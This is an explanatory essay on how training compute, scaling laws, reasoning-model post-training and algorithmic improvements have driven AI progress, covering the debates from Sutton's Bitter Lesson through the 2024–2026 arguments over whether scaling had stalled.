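Developers soon used far more compute than falling prices alone could have provided. OpenAI found that training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go. Compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* records that OpenAI first gave doubling times of 3.5 months for training compute and 18 months for Moore's law. OpenAI later changed the Moore's law figure to two years, which lowered the increase that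 Moore's law would have produced from 12-fold to 7-fold.

OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had grown by a factor of 300,000 since 2012, whereas doubling every two years would have produced a factor of only 7. Specialized chips supplied some of the remaining factor of about 43,000, but OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. A forecast based on how much computation $1,000 buys would have missed almost all of this growth.

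Spending could not grow at that rate for long. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Spending that started at $5 million and grew tenfold each year would pass $1 trillion in a little over five years. Within two months of OpenAI's estimate, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable.

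The growth of the largest training runs did slow. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the increase would have been more than 500-fold. Sevilla and colleagues compiled a dataset of 123 notable systems and separated those that used the most compute from the rest.

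| Analysis | Systems | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Largest training runs | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months |
| Lyzhov | Largest training runs | 2018–2020 | More than 2 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Ordinary notable systems | 2010–2022 | About 6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Unusually large systems | 2015–2022 | About 10 months |

The differences come largely from a few Go programs whose training compute was far above the trend. Measured growth is very fast if the analysis ends with these programs and almost zero if it starts with them. Sevilla and colleagues were not confident that the largest systems formed a separate group, and they used only 16 systems to estimate that group's growth. But all their estimates for the years after 2010 show faster growth than the doubling every 21 months they found for 1952 to 2010.

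### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that throughout the history of AI, the most successful methods have been those that make use of growing compute. He observed that researchers tend to treat their compute as fixed, so they try to improve their programs by adding human knowledge. This helps at first, but the gains level off, and the added knowledge makes a program harder to scale up. In slightly more time than a typical project takes, much more compute becomes available, and a simpler method based on search or learning performs better.

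Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. McCarthy had regarded Deep Blue's heavy use of search as a sign that programmers did not understand chess. Sutton thought the researchers who wanted programs to play as people do were mistaken.

Sutton's essay explains past successes well but is less useful for forecasting. He chose four fields in which general methods had already won, and did not count projects that had plenty of compute and failed. He also gave no estimate of how much compute any future ability would need.

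About a week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that Sutton had overlooked the human work in these systems. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same feature detectors everywhere in an image, so its designers had built in the knowledge that an object looks the same wherever it appears. People also label the training images and choose the network's structure. Brooks argued that deep learning still needed human ingenuity but had moved it to these tasks.

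A later experiment supports both men. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained image-recognition networks with much less built-in knowledge of images than convolutional networks have. They did slightly worse than convolutional networks when both were trained on about a million images, but matched or beat them after training on up to 300 million. More data could replace some of the human design, as Sutton expected, but the networks needed a great deal of it.

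Brooks also objected to the cost. Only very large companies could afford to train many of the new networks, and he thought this was an unsustainable way to make progress. He cited computer architects who reported that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. Twenty years was too pessimistic for GPUs. The RTX 5080 of 2025 is about 36 times as fast as AlexNet's GTX 580 of 2010, a doubling every two and three-quarter years. Brooks was right that most universities could not keep up with the spending, but the companies kept increasing it.

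### The scaling laws

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which made the benefit of more compute measurable. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, by assigning a probability to each possibility. Its loss is a measure of its prediction error, and a lower loss means that it gave the actual next token a higher probability. Kaplan's team trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss followed a simple formula, provided each model had the best size for its compute budget:

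L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant the team fitted to its results. Multiplying the compute by 10 multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of about 11%. If the loss starts at 2.0, the typical probability the model gives to the right token rises from about 14% to 17%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

A scaling law like this gave laboratories a reason to spend more, because they could use cheap experiments to estimate the results of an expensive one. It also showed how quickly the cost of further improvement rises. The formula cannot hold forever, since it predicts a loss close to zero with enough compute, and nobody can always predict the next word of a text. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the trend must level off.

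OpenAI tested the trend with GPT-3, which it described in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2 had in 2019, and its loss stayed close to the predicted curve. GPT-3 could also perform a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, without further training, and it did this much better than smaller models did. This made the scaling laws more important, because one large model could now do work that had previously required a separate program for each task.

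Two years later, DeepMind found that developers had been dividing their compute badly between model size and data. Kaplan's results implied that with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five times as large and use about twice as much text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded in 2022 that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They thought Kaplan's team had gone wrong partly by not adjusting its training settings to the length of each run. Their own formula separates the two causes of error:

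L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the estimated loss for a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited data. DeepMind tested the new balance by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Applying the formula to both shows why Chinchilla did better.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
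|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted total loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Score on a broad exam, MMLU | 60% | 67.5% |

Gopher was large enough but was trained on too little text. GPT-3 had the same problem, with fewer than two training tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. Compute alone did not determine how well a model performed, so forecasters also had to ask whether developers could find enough text. The recommended balance between model size and training data had also changed substantially within about two years, which is a reason for caution about long extrapolations.

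### From loss to abilities

Chinchilla's predicted loss was only 3% lower than Gopher's, but its exam score was more than seven points higher. A small change in loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do, and the scaling laws do not describe how the two are related.

GPT-3's abilities improved unevenly with size. The full model added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, while the next largest version, with 13 billion parameters, was right only about half the time. But even the full model, when given a few examples, did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

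Jason Wei and colleagues at Google and elsewhere collected many such cases in 2022 and called them "emergent abilities", meaning that they appear in large models but not in smaller ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the scoring, which can make gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time, independently of the others, answers correctly 11% of the time. At 95% per token, it answers correctly 60% of the time.

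This explanation makes the jumps less mysterious, but a forecaster still needs to know how accurate each step must be before a model is useful. OpenAI made some progress on this with GPT-4 in 2023. It predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and it also predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems. But it reported that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

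The scaling laws describe only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Later training also changes what a model can do for its users. In 2022 OpenAI trained models further on examples written by people and on people's ratings of the models' answers. People preferred the answers of one of these models, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Nobody could predict the date of human-level AI from a loss curve, because nobody knew what loss it required or how much later training could add.

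### Who believed in scaling

The heads of the leading laboratories showed their confidence mainly through spending. OpenAI built each GPT model much larger than the last, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in 2019 and announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023. Several of the researchers who wrote the scaling-law paper, including Dario Amodei, who had held a similar view since 2017, left OpenAI and helped found its competitor Anthropic in 2021. But Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, repeatedly argued that larger language models would not lead to human-level intelligence.

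Outside the laboratories, many researchers were skeptical of scaling. Brooks reported that participants at a National Academy of Sciences workshop in 2019 preferred building structure into networks over simply adding compute. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) warned that compute requirements were becoming a constraint on progress. It found that these requirements were growing faster than the known theoretical minimum, which left room for more efficient methods.

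The clearest measure of this skepticism is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. About 17% agreed that existing techniques, with the compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents had expected this view to be much more popular, so the supposed consensus in NLP was partly a mistaken belief about what other researchers thought.

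The question stated a strong claim, which a researcher could reject while still considering scaling the main source of recent progress. A narrow majority agreed that recent large models were significant steps toward artificial general intelligence. The survey used answers from 327 active authors, about 5% of those eligible. Of these respondents, 73% worked in universities, so the results are weak evidence of opinion inside the companies that trained the largest models. The survey took place in May and June 2022, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

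Broader surveys of AI researchers suggest that opinion changed after that release. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which 65% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first. Their median forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2061. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the question in the summer of 2022 and got almost the same date, even though GPT-3 and the scaling laws had appeared since the first survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that a survey a year later gave a date of 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey.

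These dates depend heavily on the wording of the goal. In 2016, when the question was about full automation of labor, the median respondent gave a 50% chance only after 100 years. But the 2022 and 2023 surveys used the same wording for the tasks question, so wording does not explain the 13-year change. The later survey drew on more conferences and journals, which may explain part of the change.

In surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave the same 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of human-level AI.

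## The partial retreat from scaling since late 2024

In November 2024 several news organizations reported that the newest large models had disappointed the companies training them. According to The Information, OpenAI staff found that Orion, the intended successor to GPT-4, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet and later cofounded OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had leveled off.

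"Scaling is over" became a common summary, but people used it to make three different claims. The strongest is that more pretraining no longer improves models. The second is that more compute alone will not produce general AI, however much it improves each model. The weakest is that compute now improves models more when used for reinforcement learning, or for longer reasoning before a model answers, than when used for pretraining. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the other two.

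### A large GPT-4.5 and a smaller GPT-5

OpenAI already had another use for its compute. In September 2024 it released an early version of o1, a reasoning model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make those steps more productive. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (January 2025) reports that larger training runs had met difficulties since GPT-4 and that developers were moving compute to deployment, when a model works on users' requests.

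OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. On the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, it solved 37% of the problems, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's smaller standard model. But o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost a small fraction as much to use as GPT-4.5, solved 87%. OpenAI charged developers 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and within two months announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service.

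GPT-5 followed in August 2025. The research group Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier whole-numbered generation had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before.

Epoch AI's explanation is that new reasoning methods made post-training far more productive. Post-training covers everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, and most developers had spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Epoch AI estimated that the new methods cut the pretraining needed for a given performance about tenfold, though this figure is rough and varies with the test. In its illustration, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training to match a model that had used $200 million of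 pretraining and $2 million of post-training.

This doesn't explain why OpenAI did not apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI's explanation was that OpenAI was short of time, because experiments on a larger model are slower and cost more, good training problems take months to collect, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. Epoch AI was inferring OpenAI's motives from outside the company, but its explanation fits the sequence of releases.

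The cheap gains could not last long. Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, spending of $2 million would grow to $200 million in eight months, and post-training would then cost as much as the pretraining it was meant to replace. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to start growing again, and predicted that GPT-6 would use much more than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

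Spending on compute did not fall. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and projected $9 billion for 2025, using uncertain figures from The Information. These totals include experiments, whereas most discussions of training compute count only the final run. So OpenAI could spend less on the final run for GPT-5 and more on developing it.

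Many researchers outside the companies doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce general AI. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought this was unlikely or very unlikely. The survey is weak evidence of a retreat, because most academics had never held the belief that the companies were supposedly giving up. Only about 17% of language researchers had endorsed a similarly strong claim in 2022.

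### Sutskever and Amodei

Sutskever carried more weight as a skeptic, since few people had done more to establish scaling. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tried many ideas to see what worked, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when they scaled up one approach. He said the field was now returning to research. The dates are loose, since a year earlier he had told Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling.

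Sutskever thought companies had liked pretraining because it was a low-risk investment. More data and compute predictably improved the results, while a research project might yield nothing. But data is finite, so the method must eventually change. Reinforcement learning can use a great deal of compute, but in its simple form a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a score, and it learns little from each long attempt. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

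His deeper objection was that models generalize much worse than people do. He described a model that fixes one bug but introduces another, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. He compared such models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique, but has a less successful career than a classmate who did well after 100 hours. Developers may make this worse by choosing training tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on. That would also explain why the models' economic effect lagged behind their test scores.

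The comparison shows that current training is inefficient, but an inefficient method can still achieve a lot if developers can pay for the extra practice. Sutskever still saw value in compute. He spoke of a return to research "just with big computers", and granted that having much more compute helps anyone who wants to build the very best system.

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that he still believed the hypothesis he had written down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute". According to this hypothesis, clever techniques matter little compared with about seven factors, of which the amount of compute is only one. The others include the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, and a goal that remains useful as training grows, such as predicting text or completing tasks. The remaining factors keep the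 calculation numerically stable.

Amodei said that reinforcement learning now scaled as pretraining had, with each tenfold increase in training time adding about the same number of points to scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks. Patel objected that there was no public scaling law for reinforcement learning. Amodei's evidence was mostly internal, although he noted that other companies had published similar curves for mathematics.

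Amodei expected reinforcement learning to generalize as developers added more kinds of tasks, just as pretraining had generalized with broader data in the early GPT models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other text, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to handle tasks it had not been trained for. He agreed that models need far more text than any person ever reads, and called this a genuine puzzle that probably did not matter. He suggested that pretraining does some of what evolution did for the human brain.

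So Amodei and Sutskever disagreed mainly about whether practice on enough different tasks will produce general skill or whether that requires a new way of learning. Amodei was about 90% confident that there would be what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His main technical doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. Each man's view also suited his company's business. Anthropic sells large models, while Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had less money than its rivals and was betting on new research.

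### Pretraining loss in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI released data that bear directly on whether pretraining had stopped working. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them on held-out text from its own source code. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports the main values and the abilities that Pachocki associated with them. The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next token is e^(−loss).

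| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki associated with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Major results on open mathematical problems |
| Not yet reached | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Further important abilities, of unknown kind |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) took the chart, which runs through GPT-6.2 Astra, as confirmation that pretraining had kept improving. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published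 the company's own falling curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The claim that pretraining no longer improves models was wrong.

The retreat from scaling was an understandable mistake. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that OpenAI's perplexity chart shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from GPT-4.5. The large fall in perplexity began with GPT-5.3. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came from post-training and reasoning.

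Part of the flat stretch may come from the measurement. With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and if the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so an improved model can have the same loss as before. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had little test data, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artifact. Mowshowitz thought this possible but unlikely.

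The chart also can't show how much of the fall came from scaling, because it plots loss against dates. Raschka wanted to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Larger runs would lower the loss, but so would better methods or a greater share of code in the training text. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) offered a plausible explanation for the sudden change. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and then use the extra compute it had acquired. On this account, the loss fell quickly partly because OpenAI was catching up, so the fast decline may not continue.

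Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Pachocki compared GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model from 2025, and found that o3 solved 92% of a set of AIME problems while GPT-4o solved 9%, even though the two have the same pretraining loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with equal pretraining loss, scores on a broad index of abilities rose 52% as fast as the best scores among all the downloadable reasoning models, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. About half of the progress in these models therefore came from outside pretraining, although Ivanov was unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models.

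Epoch AI's forecast about GPT-6 looks right, but the public evidence is indirect. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. That is consistent with a larger training run, but the pretraining investment could also have gone into better data.

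The mathematical results are harder to reconcile with Sutskever's expectations. According to Cornelißen, Pachocki recalled that solutions to long-open problems began to arrive one after another once OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. More pretraining and more reinforcement learning together brought a large change within a year. But proofs are among the easiest kinds of work to check, so these successes don't show whether the same training will produce good judgment on questions whose answers nobody can score.

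### Compute or better methods?

Researchers have tried to separate the contribution of methods from that of compute by measuring how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites two well-known results. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Hardware that doubled in speed every two years would have improved only 11-fold in that time. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023, and their estimate is the source of Epoch AI's eight-month halving time.

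Ho's team inferred its figure from the published results of hundreds of models. Developers who use the newest methods also tend to use the most compute, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Whitfill argued that correcting for this could lower the estimate about tenfold.

Gundlach's team instead ran experiments, removing one technique at a time from a small modern language model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most techniques cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the network design, cut it by a factor of 7.9 compared with a typical model of the early 2010s, although multiplying the separate savings had predicted 21.7. Even with generous allowances for techniques the team did not test, the total stayed below 100, far short of 22,000.

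Gundlach's team found that most of the missing gain came from the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, lets each token draw directly on the others in a passage. The team trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

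A little algebra shows why. Suppose that the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^−a for the old design and as C^−b for the new one, where C is compute and b is larger than a. The saving at equal loss is then:

C_old / C_new = constant × C_new^(b/a − 1)

Because b/a is more than 1, the saving increases with every increase in compute and has no single value. The team extended its curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and added two other sources of improvement:

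352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla's balance of data and size) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The gains multiply, so the team compared their logarithms. By that measure, the switch to Transformers and the better balance of data and model size account for 88% of the total. Both save much more in large training runs than in small ones.

The figure of 352 relies on a long extrapolation. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Chinchilla had over 2,000 times as many. A small error in either exponent becomes a large one when extrapolated that far, and the team acknowledged that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. When the team varied the difference between the exponents by 25%, the same two changes still supplied most of the gain. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than Ho's estimate. The evidence that the advantage of Transformers grows is stronger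 than the evidence for how large it was in 2023.

Better data may explain some of the remaining difference, since Gundlach's team ran no experiments on it. Patel and Han (2026) tested the effect of data in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests rather than by loss, which is hard to compare between models trained on different text. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

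These results are compatible with Gundlach's. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so they could not have detected the largest change. Their use of small models also favors improvements in data, because a small network has little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large one may do better with a bigger collection of lower average quality. They also argued that the main benefit of model research was to make very large runs possible. Without it, training becomes unstable or exceeds the available memory as models grow. Savings measured at a fixed, small budget do not include that benefit.

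The measured rate of progress depends on which older design is used for comparison. Gundlach's team considered a series of ever larger models with a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two when measured against ordinary Transformers. Epoch AI also noted that when a large model generates training text for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's training compute should include the larger model's.

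Such findings make it hard to treat hardware and software as separate causes. Gundlach's team estimated that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better methods might reduce the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law. Only developers with very large budgets got the much larger reductions. In her forecast, Cotra multiplied growth in spending by a separate trend in algorithms, but if the best methods help mainly in large runs, a slowdown in spending would slow algorithmic progress too.

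Gundlach's team added that small experiments can make an important method look unimpressive, so limited compute may also delay its discovery. That would explain how software could follow hardware, as Moravec believed. The Transformer only partly fits this explanation. Google's researchers trained the largest version in their 2017 paper on eight graphics processors in three and a half days, and it already beat the best translation systems. Its value as the basis for general-purpose models became clear only after other developers had trained it with far more compute.
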